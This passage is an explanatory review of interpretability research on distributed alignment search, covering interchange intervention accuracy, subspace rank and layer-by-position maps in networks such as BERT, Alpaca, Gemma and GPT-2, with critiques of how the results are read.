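Suppose the base input has $D_{wx} = 3$ and $D_{yz} = 0$, so the answer is "false", and the source input has $D_{wx} = 0$. After swapping in the source's $D_{wx}$, both pairs should match, so the counterfactual label is "true". A swap in layer 1 produces this answer because the second layer then computes everything from the new values. Swapping $D_{wx}$ in layer 2 leaves the answer "false" because the neuron for $D_{wx} - D_{yz}$ still has its old value of 3. Correcting it would require recomputing $|D_{wx} - D_{yz}|$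 from the source's first difference and the base's second, which copying coordinates can't do.

In the extreme case, a layer keeps only the final answer. Knowing whether $L_b = R_b$ and whether $L_s = R_s$ does not help predict whether $L_s = R_b$, so every edit that combines the two answers scores 50%. The scores for layer 3 of the trained network resemble this pattern.

Scores also fall with depth on held-out data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* with ten seeds and 10,000 new test interventions. With linear subspaces, the scores for both relations and for the left relation fell substantially in layer 3, whereas in the original experiment they had already collapsed in layer 2. The depth at which the relations merge evidently depends on the training run or its settings.

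Sutter and colleagues also measured the smallest distances between the hidden states of different inputs. In layer 1, the closest two states with different answers are 0.024 apart, and the closest two that differ in at least one relation are 0.011 apart. In layer 3, these distances are 0.089 and 0.015. The very close pairs in layer 3 must mostly be inputs with the same answer but opposite relations, such as one where both pairs match and one where neither does. The network separates the two answers but leaves these inputs near each other, as we would expect if it were merging the relations. It does not erase the relations completely, because accuracy no longer falls with depth when states are swapped through a nonlinear alignment map.

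### What single neurons can do

Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two ways of swapping ordinary neurons. The first, a brute-force search, slides a window of neighbouring neurons along the layer and keeps the best position. It reaches 0.60 for both relations in layer 1. The second rounds the best rotation DAS found to the nearest assignment of coordinates to neurons, by repeatedly matching the largest remaining entry of the rotation matrix. It reaches 0.73.

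The second method also swaps plain neurons and reaches 0.73, so the brute-force search, which tried only 32 candidates, missed better groups. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every group of 16 neurons in a 32-neuron layer would take $6 \times 10^8$ seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. We therefore don't know from this comparison how well the best group of neurons would do, but it does show that the directions DAS found are far from aligned with individual neurons.

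DAS should never score lower than a window of neurons of the same size, because a rotation can pick out any set of neurons. Yet for the left relation in layer 3, the brute-force score is 0.57 and the DAS scores are all 0.50. An identical brute-force row appears in the results for BERT, probably because of a copying error. The mistake is more likely in the BERT table, since the discussion of the equality network quotes the 0.60 from this row.

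### Entailment and negation in BERT

For the second sweep, Geiger and colleagues used MoNLI, a dataset that *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) introduced. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word, and the model must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

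The hypothesised algorithm has two variables, whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word and whether the sentences contain a negation. The algorithm outputs the first variable, reversed if there is a negation. This has the same logical form as "L equals R", so the same floor of 50% applies if both variables are true about half the time. The 2020 paper had found, using earlier intervention methods, that BERT follows this algorithm on large subsets of the data.

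Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly. They then swapped subspaces of the classification token's 768-dimensional state. This token is a marker at the start of the input, and its final state determines the answer.

| Hypothesis | Rank | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Negation and word entailment | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
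| Negation and word entailment | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Word entailment only | 64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Word entailment only | 128 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Word entailment only | 256 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of the hypothesis's word | 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Identity of the hypothesis's word | 128 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Identity of the hypothesis's word | 256 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

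Rank makes little difference here, perhaps because even the smallest subspace has 64 dimensions. The scores rise and then fall with depth. The equality network has all four objects in its first layer, but BERT's classification token can only get information from the other tokens through attention.

At layer 7, word entailment scores 0.88 on its own, but the test with both variables scores only 0.65, possibly because negation has not yet reached the classification token. In that case, every swap that involves negation would score 0.50. If swaps of word entailment alone, negation alone and both together are equally common, the average would be (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.63. This is close to the measured value, but the table does not split the score by type of swap, so we can't confirm the explanation.

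At layer 11 and rank 256, swapping word entailment alone works on practically every pair. Copying those 256 dimensions from the source into the base produces the same state as copying the other 512 from the base into the source, so the other 512 must carry negation intact. The dip to 0.86 for both variables at that layer and rank therefore doesn't mean that negation has merged into the answer. Either negation needs more than 256 dimensions there or gradient descent found a poor subspace.

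All these scores are the best of three seeds on the training pairs, which hardly matters for the equality network. A $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space has $k(d-k)$ free parameters. That is 64 for a rank-8 subspace of a 16-dimensional space, and Geiger and colleagues fitted it to 640,000 pairs. The same search on an untrained network of this size also stays at chance. For BERT, a rank-256 subspace has 131,072 free parameters, and they fitted the one for word entailment to only 10,000 pairs, so these scores could be noticeably too high.

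### Splitting the subspace with a second rotation

Even with a perfect score for $w = x$, the subspace could hold either the relation itself or $w$ and $x$ separately, with later layers comparing them. We can't tell these cases apart from the score because swapping both objects also swaps the relation between them.

To distinguish these cases, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation that had found the subspace for the relation and learned a second rotation inside that subspace. They trained half of the subspace's dimensions to carry the identity of a single object or word, and swapped only that half. Accuracy was 0.50 or 0.51 at every rank in the equality network, but 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 in layer 9 of BERT. They concluded that the equality network computes an abstract relation, while BERT's apparent representation of entailment is a data structure that stores the two words.

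For the equality network, the second rotation adds little to the first table, because any subspace inside the relation's subspace is also a subspace of layer 1, and the search for the first object had already failed across the whole layer. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million random inputs in their own version of the network and found no two with the same hidden state, so some trace of the individual objects remains despite the failed search.

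When Geiger and colleagues searched BERT's whole state at layer 9 for a rank-64 subspace that carries the word, they got 0.94. The second rotation gave a subspace of the same rank that scores 0.97, so the direct search had again missed a better one. The BERT result also has a different and more serious weakness, because its source inputs may not separate the word from the relation. A random word often has no clear entailment relation to the base's premise word, so Geiger and colleagues chose a new word that is more general or more specific than the premise word. They appear to have built the source input from the new word and the same premise word.

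If the base and source pairs share their first word, copying the source's second word predicts the same output as copying the source's relation. For example, if the base pair is "taxi" and "car" and the source pair is "taxi" and "minicab", copying the second word gives "taxi" and "minicab", where the first does not entail the second. Copying the relation also gives "does not entail". A subspace that held only the relation could then score 100% as a representation of the word. A base of "taxi" and "vehicle" with a source of "vehicle" and "car" would distinguish the word from the relation, because copying the second word gives "taxi" and "car", which is an entailment, and copying the relation gives "does not entail".

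## How accuracy changes with rank in language models

Researchers can't run a separate search for every rank when a state has thousands of dimensions, so they either test a few ranks or learn the rank by gradient descent.

### Fixed ranks and learned boundaries

Chang and colleagues tried ten ranks from 16 to 1152 on Gemma-2-2B, which is a typical grid. A grid shows accuracy only at the ranks it contains. If the experimenter tests ranks 16 and 32 but none in between, a variable that needs 17 dimensions looks the same as one that needs 30.

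Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the grid with a rank that the search learns. Their method, Boundless DAS, rotates the state as usual and then gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1. For a variable whose coordinates lie between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, the weight is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

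and the swap becomes a mixture of the base and source coordinates:

$$z'_i = (1-m_i)\,z_{b,i} + m_i\,z_{s,i}$$

The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them, and a higher temperature $\beta$ makes the edges more gradual. With boundaries at 0 and 400 and $\beta = 50$, coordinate 350 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 450 has a weight of 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$, coordinate 399 has a weight above 0.9999 and coordinate 401 has a weight below 0.0001. Wu and colleagues lower $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1 during training and round the weights to 0 or 1 for the final test.

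The boundary can be learned because its edge is gradual. Moving a sharp boundary from 400.2 to 400.3 changes nothing, so the loss has no gradient there. At $\beta = 50$, the same move slightly changes the weights of a few hundred coordinates, and the gradient indicates whether a wider or narrower swap would lower the loss. By the end of training, the edge is so sharp that the boundary hardly moves.

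In the runs on the language model Alpaca, the successful boundaries finally enclosed 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400 per variable, and accuracy stayed stable while they shrank. These widths don't measure how many dimensions the variables have. The hypotheses that fitted Alpaca best used yes/no variables, and a single direction can hold one of those. The loss is cross-entropy, with no term for width. Once the rotation has put the useful directions well inside the boundaries, and the remaining ones make no difference, moving a boundary does not change the loss. The final width then depends on the starting width, the temperature schedule and the number of training steps.

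Wu and colleagues also gave all the variables in a hypothesis the same width, so a variable that needs few dimensions gets as many as the one that needs the most. Stable accuracy during shrinking shows that the wider swaps were unnecessary. Testing whether an even narrower swap would fail requires fixing the rank at 100, 50 or 10 and searching again.

### Twenty-two dimensions for a two-digit number

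Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used a grid on Gemma4-12B-it, a model with $d = 3840$ that accepts text and images. The model added or subtracted whole numbers, with results from 0 to 99, and each problem was given as text or as a picture of that text. They swapped subspaces at layer 43 of 48, at the last token of the prompt, and counted a swap as successful only if the model wrote the source's whole answer.

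They compared ranks 16, 22 and 32 and chose 22, the smallest that kept at least 90% of the rank-32 accuracy in all four conditions. Rank 16 fell short in two of them. Their standard runs used at most 128 test pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 90% threshold permits a loss of 8 points from that accuracy, only a little more than two standard errors. With new pairs, they might well have chosen a different rank. Rank 22 is a convenient setting for their later experiments, not an estimate of how many dimensions a number takes up.

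Those later experiments do show what the 22 dimensions are for. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and its output layer scores each digit by comparing the state with a vector for that digit. The differences among the ten digit vectors span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues removed these nine from the swapped subspace, and for comparison removed nine random ones:

| Condition | Full subspace | Digit directions removed | Nine random directions removed |
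|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, text | 82.6% | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| Subtraction, text | 86.5% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| Addition, image | 74.7% | 0.5% | 33.9% |
| Subtraction, image | 69.5% | 0.3% | 56.0% |

They then split the subspace into the nine dimensions most closely aligned with the digit vectors and 13 that are perpendicular to all of them. Swapping only the nine made the model write the source's first digit in 94.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the 13. The 13 affected the second digit. When the nine came from a run with the answer 52 and the 13 from a run with the answer 57, the model usually wrote 57. In 69.2% of all such combinations, it wrote the answer from the run that supplied the 13.

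A study that scored only the first digit would therefore have found that nine dimensions are nearly enough. The rank at which accuracy levels off depends on how much of the output the score covers.

The accuracies from swapping separate groups of directions also don't add up to the full accuracy. Juan and colleagues ordered the 22 dimensions by how well they matched the periodic patterns that numbers form in the model's states. Swapping the best-matched 11 recovered 23% of the full accuracy, and swapping the other 11 recovered about 7%. The remaining 70% appeared only when they swapped both halves. We would expect this because accuracy counts an answer only when it ranks above every other answer, so two swaps that each move the output halfway can both score close to zero. A sudden rise in accuracy may therefore come from a small final change in the output rather than from a direction with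 a special role.

### A sweep that scores a classifier

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions encode whether an answer is correct. They gave models questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, each with a correct or an incorrect answer. They ran DAS on five models, using one layer per model and nine ranks from 1 to 32. They scored DAS by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where chance is 0.5.

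| Model | Best rank | AUC at best rank | AUC at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the causal effect fits into at most five dimensions. But their swap is meant to flip a trained classifier's prediction of whether the answer is correct, not the language model's own output. The sweep therefore measures how many dimensions it takes to flip that prediction, and the model's later layers play no part in it.

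If the classifier is linear, like the other probes in the paper, its prediction depends only on the state's component along one weight vector. Swapping that component transfers the source's score completely, so rank 1 would be enough whatever the language model does. A best rank of 3 or 5 would then only reflect how well the search did with limited data.

The drop at rank 32 could similarly come from overfitting, because a rank-32 subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional state has about 23,500 free parameters, and Cho and colleagues worked with 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset. Replacing too much of the state cannot explain the drop. The base and source answers have opposite labels, and the swap is supposed to produce the source's label. If the classifier reads the whole state, a full-rank swap gives it the source's state, and it performs as well as usual. The drops are between 1 and 3.5 points,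 and all come from a single random seed.

The paper has evidence that a model's representation of correctness affects what it writes. Adding the probe's direction to the state of Qwen2-7B while it generated answers, at a strength between −5 and +5, changed the share of wrong answers from 61% to 52%. As the paper notes, this shows that one direction has an effect but doesn't limit how many others do. The number of dimensions the model uses for correctness is still unknown.

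### Hypotheses with different numbers of variables

Rank also affects which hypothesis looks best. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven Qwen and Olmo models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". A model might convert both lengths to a common unit and compare them, or it might combine two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example, the number cue favours 110 cm by a factor of 92 and the unit cue favours 1.2 m by a factor of 100.

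In close comparisons of metric lengths, the directions of two rough cues, the number difference and the unit difference, explain 76% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference, compared with 2% for the true ratio of the lengths. Intervening on subspaces for these cues also shifted the output more effectively than intervening on subspaces for the alternatives.

The second kind of evidence depends on how the experimenter allocates dimensions. If each hypothesis gets 512 dimensions, a one-variable hypothesis can use all 512 for its variable, while a two-variable hypothesis has 256 for each. Giving each variable 512 dimensions instead favors the two-variable hypothesis, which then covers twice as much of the state. The evidence for a hypothesis is convincing only if it has higher accuracy than its rival under both rules.

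### Parts that move the answer further than the whole state

Judging a subspace by how far it shifts the output has another weakness. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the shift from DAS with the shift from patching the whole state. They measure both in log odds $z$, the model's score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer. The total effect $T$ is the change in $z$ from replacing the base input with the source input. The whole-state effect $G$ is the change in $z$ from patching the entire state at a site.

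At the readout, the state after the last layer at the last token, $G$ equals $T$ because the model computes its output from that state alone. In 14 models and 90 tasks, DAS at rank 1 typically moved the log odds there by 1.6 to 3 times $T$. We might have expected $T to be the most that any swap there could achieve, because the counterfactual label in every task is the source's own answer.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference between the two states is $\Delta = h_s - h_b = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the log odds $z$ is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state changes $z$ by $w^\top\Delta = 1$. Swapping only the component along a unit vector $v$ changes $z$ by $(w^\top v)(v^\top\Delta)$, which is $1.31 \times 0.92 = 1.21$ for $v = (0.92, 0.38)$, the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$.

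The swap along $v$ adds (0.85, 0.35) to the base state, which changes the second coordinate even though it is the same in the base and the source. The output is sensitive to that coordinate, so the log odds rise too far. Swapping the perpendicular direction as well would move the coordinate back and lower $z$ by 0.21, bringing the total to 1 again. In general, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as $z$ is roughly linear between the two states. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the others combined have the opposite effect.

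For many pairs at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect these effects in a matrix, with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pairs:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big]$$

Let its eigenvalues be $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. They proved that, to first order, the largest average effect of any rank-$k$ swap is the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues, and the whole-state effect is the sum of all of them:

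$$\max_{\text{rank } k} \text{effect} \approx \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k, \qquad G \approx \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d$$

So the best achievable effect grows with rank while the eigenvalues are positive, stays level while they are zero, and falls while they are negative, reaching $G$ at full rank. At the readout, no trained DAS subspace significantly exceeded this bound in any of 41,286 tests on 13 of the models, at any rank tested. The exception is Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final scores nonlinearly.

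### Two answers and twenty names

Many tasks have only two possible answers, such as "great" and "terrible" for a film review. The gradient $w$ at the readout then points in almost the same direction for every pair, and $M$ has just one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The maximum effect is therefore $\lambda_1$ at every rank from 1 to $d-1$, and it drops to $G$ only at full rank. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average change of the state,

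$$\frac{\lambda_1}{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The median angle in the two-answer tasks is 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

The measurements support this. Raising the rank from 1 to any value up to 64 increased the bound by a median of less than 2% of $T$ in each model, and the effect of DAS at higher ranks was 97–101% of its effect at rank 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained a swap of everything except one learned direction. This swap exceeded $T$ in 1,129 of 1,149 combinations of model and task.

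In any task with two answers, the effect at the readout is therefore guaranteed to be flat from rank 1 onwards, even if the variable that determines the answer occupies fifty dimensions in the middle layers.

Results differ for name identification, where the model reads a sentence such as "While Jessica and Andrew were working at the store, Andrew gave a ring to" and should continue with "Jessica". In the source input, Jessica is the giver, so "Andrew" is correct. DAS at rank 1 reaches about 1.8 $T$ when all sentences use the same two names, but its median for each model is only 0.15 to 0.23 $T$ with twenty names.

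The twenty-name test sets contain 43 or 44 different pairs of answers, and the direction that turns "Jessica" into "Andrew" has little effect on other names. The simplest case of this has two pairs, one with $w = \Delta = (1, 0)$ and the other with $w = \Delta = (0, 1)$. The whole-state effect is 1 for both pairs. Any one direction has an average effect of one half, and it takes two directions to reach 1.

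At rank 16, DAS exceeded $T$ in all 27 combinations of model and twenty-name task version, with median effects per model of 1.13 to 1.60 $T$. Twenty name vectors differ along at most 19 dimensions, just as ten digit vectors differ along at most nine, so a rank-16 subspace has room for most of the name contrasts. It can also once again leave out directions that would counteract the change in output. The slow rise comes from the number of possible answers and isn't evidence that the model spreads the recipient's identity over 16 dimensions.

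In other tasks with more than two answers, such as choosing among several verb forms, the effect of DAS changed by no more than 0.02 $T$ between ranks 1 and 16, even though the bound on the test pairs grew by 0.36 to 1.74 $T$. The extra directions that would have helped on the test pairs were evidently not those that helped on the training pairs.

### How the training loss creates the excess

The loss determines which of the effects allowed by the eigenvalues DAS finds. Standard DAS minimises the cross-entropy against the source's answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 70% on the source input, a swap that reproduced this probability exactly would still have a sizeable loss. The loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%, so gradient descent turns the subspace towards directions that push the probability above 70%.

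Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the squared difference between the effect of the swap and $T$ for each pair. They changed nothing else and started from the same initial directions. The effects of the trained directions then differed from $T$ by a median of 3%. With cross-entropy, the directions DAS found had effects greater than $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could exceed it.

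Nearly all the exceptions fit the explanation too. In 27 of the 28, the base's answer was "ever", a word that normally needs a negation or something similar before it. The models gave it a probability of about 0.5% or less. Most of the achievable gain in log odds came from lowering the score of "ever" further. That barely changes the cross-entropy, so the DAS training objective hardly rewarded it.

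The excess remains on new pairs because the overshoot is common to all pairs. On sentence templates not used in training, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested on the two-name task.

The same thing happens in earlier layers, where Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only rank 1. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state of one verb at layer 10 moved the log odds by about 0.1 $T$, while DAS at the same site moved them by 0.86 $T$. When they held all later attention patterns fixed at their values in the base run, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 $T$. Most of the effect had come from later tokens attending more to the verb, which whole-state patching does not cause. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could affect. Using $G$ as the squared-error target for each site removed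 most of the difference.

IIA only partly reflects this, because a stronger push can raise the score only on pairs where whole-state patching fails. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at 8,800 of those 16,489 sites, with median accuracies of 33% and 16% respectively. So when the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, a higher IIA for DAS than for whole-state patching is poor evidence that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly. This does not apply to variables like the answer pointer, for which whole-state patching replaces too much.

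### Interpreting plateaus, slow rises and falls

If accuracy levels off at a low rank, the swap needs at most that many dimensions at that site to produce the scored output on those pairs. This is weak evidence of how the model stores the variable when the site is close to the output and there are only two possible answers, since almost any variable would give the same curve there. A plateau at low rank is more informative in the middle layers when there are many possible answers, because the output layer does not force it. Even there, other dimensions may hold a second copy of the variable that did not need to be included in the swap.

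A slow rise in accuracy is compatible with a variable that occupies many directions, but a large set of answers or a score that covers several tokens can also cause one. If the rise disappears when the pairs have only two possible answers, it came from the variety of answers. Plotting the log odds next to the accuracy can show whether the effect grows steadily while accuracy changes only after the effect passes a threshold. The rise should also appear on held-out pairs.

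Accuracy should fall at high rank when the counterfactual label combines information from both inputs, as in "L equals R". If the label is instead the source's own answer, patching the whole readout state gives the model's ordinary accuracy on the source inputs. Accuracy that falls below this level at an intermediate rank suggests a failed search or overfitting. A fall from above this level down to it doesn't indicate either problem.

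A fall in accuracy at a rank far below $d$ is suspicious under either kind of label, since a state with thousands of dimensions usually has plenty of harmless directions left to add. A researcher can check such a fall by starting the higher-rank search from the lower-rank solution. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not do this when they searched for the largest possible effect at higher ranks, and in three tasks with Pythia-160m they found a smaller effect than they had at rank 1.

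## Where a variable appears across layers and token positions

Researchers who vary both the layer and the token position get a grid with one IIA for each combination of layer and position. In 2023, Wu and colleagues made such a grid to study how Alpaca decides whether a price lies in a given range. Alpaca is a version of the language model LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Four ways to check a price

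Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if something cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave the price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would always be right:

- Check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the rest to the final step.
- Check the price against the lower bound and the upper bound separately, then require both.
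- Compute the midpoint of the range, then compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Store the range as a single unit, then test the price against it.

Suppose the base input has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source input has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer to both is "no", because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. Copying the result of the lower-bound check from the source into the base makes the base price count as high enough. The base price is also below the base's upper bound of 7.50, so the counterfactual label is "yes".

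Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer from 0 to 30, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. For each pair of layer and token, the search determined the rank, and they kept the best result from three seeds.

| High-level variable | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both checks | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
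| Midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range itself | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two hypotheses with boundary checks reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, while the other two stay close to their floor. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because the subspace is trained to produce the right answer, so a swap sometimes corrects an error.

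The low scores for the midpoint and the range apply only to the positions that Wu and colleagues searched. The prompt states the range before the price, so a representation of the range would most naturally occur at earlier tokens. Alpaca must keep the two bounds in some form until it can compare them with the price. The map suggests that Alpaca finishes the comparisons soon after reading the price, but it does not show that Alpaca never represents the range as a unit.

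### Computed, moved and absorbed

On the maps for the boundary checks, the bright cells, which have high IIA, lie in two regions. One is in the earlier layers, around the price and the tokens just after it, and the other is in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In most other cells, IIA is near its floor. Wu and colleagues first published the map with its layer numbers reversed, so older copies show these regions upside down.

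IIA in the earlier region is highest at position 75, shortly after the price. At layer 10 there, it is 0.83 for both checks, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. IIA drops suddenly at positions 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca has completed the checks by around position 75 and layer 10, and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy can stay low at the tokens in between because attention reads directly from any earlier token. Accuracy drops at position 75 in later layers because the last token then has its own copy of the checks. The last layer with high accuracy at a token therefore marks where later computation stops depending on that token.

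The map supports this account only indirectly, since it shows accuracy falling in one region and rising in another but not the transfer itself. A more direct test would stop the last token from attending to position 75 and measure whether the boundary checks still appear at the last token.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence of such a sequence in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. Swapping the hidden states at the two drink tokens in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink. These states record which character and container each drink belongs to. At the last token, patching in layers 34 to 52 transferred a pointer to the correct drink, and patching from layer 56 onwards transferred the drink's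 name.

A dark cell is harder to interpret than a bright one because the variable may not have arrived yet, the network may already have used it, or there may be a second copy elsewhere. In some models the architecture alone makes cells dark. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes one such model, Gemma-4-E4B-it. It has 42 layers, and the final 18 take their keys and values (the vectors that attention reads from other tokens) from earlier layers instead of computing new ones. From layer 23 onwards, no later computation reads the state of any token except the last, so swapping an earlier token's state there has no effect even if that state contains the variable.

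Summarising an accuracy map by layer can hide movement between tokens. Mueller and colleagues tested DAS on Gemma-2-2B at two positions, the correct option's letter and the last token, and kept the better result at each layer. Accuracy for the answer token averaged 95% across all layers. At least one position therefore worked at nearly every layer, but the average does not show where the information moved from one to the other.

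### Bright cells that hold only the answer

In the last layers, patching the last token's state copies the source's answer into the base run, as with the letters in the multiple-choice task. If the hypothesis also predicts the source's answer, accuracy will be high there whether or not the state still encodes the variable.

The control is a hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. The experimenter scores both hypotheses in the same cell, using pairs on which copying the variable and copying the answer predict different outputs. In the stories about drinks, Prakash and colleagues used a base input with the answer "coffee" and a source input with the answer "tea". Tea was the first drink in the source story and beer was the first in the base story, so copying the pointer should give "beer" and copying the answer should give "tea". The model's output changed from "beer" to "tea" between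 layers 52 and 56, so a high score for "tea" in a late-layer cell shows that the cell contains the answer rather than the pointer.

Vision-language models follow the same pattern. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the one to the left or right of another. They replaced the last token's whole state with the one from a source run that had different colours and a different direction. In layers 0 to 19 this had no effect. In layers 20 to 22 the model named the base colour at the source's position, and in layers 23 to 27 it named the source's colour. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) had found these three outcomes in text models. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 changed nothing and patching after layer 27 mostly gave the source's answer.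 Between those layers, the model answered the source's question about the base's text.

Wu and colleagues did not include an answer-only hypothesis, but we can calculate its maximum accuracy for an even mix of pairs. A price can be below, inside or above its range, which gives nine combinations of base and source. If all nine are equally common, copying the source's answer matches the label for the lower-bound check on six of them, or 67%, and no other rule that uses only the two answers does better. A last-token cell that scores close to 0.90 on such pairs must therefore contain more than the answer. A random rotation scored only about 0.50 in the experiment, which shows that its pairs were a different mixture, so the exact maximum for this control is unknown.

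The answer seems to contribute to the bright region at the last token. Some last-token cells also stand out on the maps for the midpoint and the range, the two hypotheses that otherwise fail. When Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", but kept the subspaces from the original prompts, IIA fell at the last token near the end of the network. The directions there were evidently tied in part to the words "yes" and "no".

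### Testing the map on changed prompts

The other tests also applied the learned subspaces to new inputs. For both checks, this table gives the correlation between each new map and the original.

| Test inputs | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Inputs that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
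| Irrelevant sentence added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" or "False" as answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Leaving out the last token's top three layers raises the correlation for "True" and "False" to 0.92. Most of the map therefore does not depend on the wording of the answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained subspaces for the lower-bound check on one range, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested them on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The best IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the new range. A subspace that encoded whether the price exceeded 5.49 dollars would have failed on the new range, so this is good evidence that the subspace holds the result of the comparison.

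On the inputs Alpaca gets wrong, the IIA is 0.71, roughly 20 points above what a swap with no effect would score. When Alpaca's answer is wrong and a swap doesn't change it, the output still matches the counterfactual label whenever that label differs from the correct answer, which happens on about half of the pairs. Wu and colleagues compare 0.71 with the task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism even when it is wrong. The higher baseline makes the evidence for this weaker than it looks.

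### Which numbers has GPT-2 added?

An experimenter can also treat a whole layer as one site. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small (12 layers, $d = 768$) until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. The prompt "X+Y+Z=" has six tokens, so concatenating their states at one layer gives a vector with 4,608 dimensions.

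The model might hold the three numbers separately, or it might have added two or all three of them, so Pîslar and colleagues tested seven variables. Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 5 = 17.

| Variable copied from the source | Value | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
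| Y + Z | 14 | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 | 17 |

Baseline accuracy is low because there are so many possible answers. If all inputs are equally common, a swap that has no effect scores 10% for a single number and 6.7% for the sum of two numbers.

Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS at all 12 layers with ranks 64, 128 and 256, and rank made little difference. We would expect this if each value has its own average state, because the 19 possible sums of two numbers then need at most 18 dimensions.

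At rank 256, each of the three numbers can be swapped on its own with high accuracy up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the total can be swapped. Between these layers, accuracy changes gradually, and X + Y and Z score highest among the variables other than the total.

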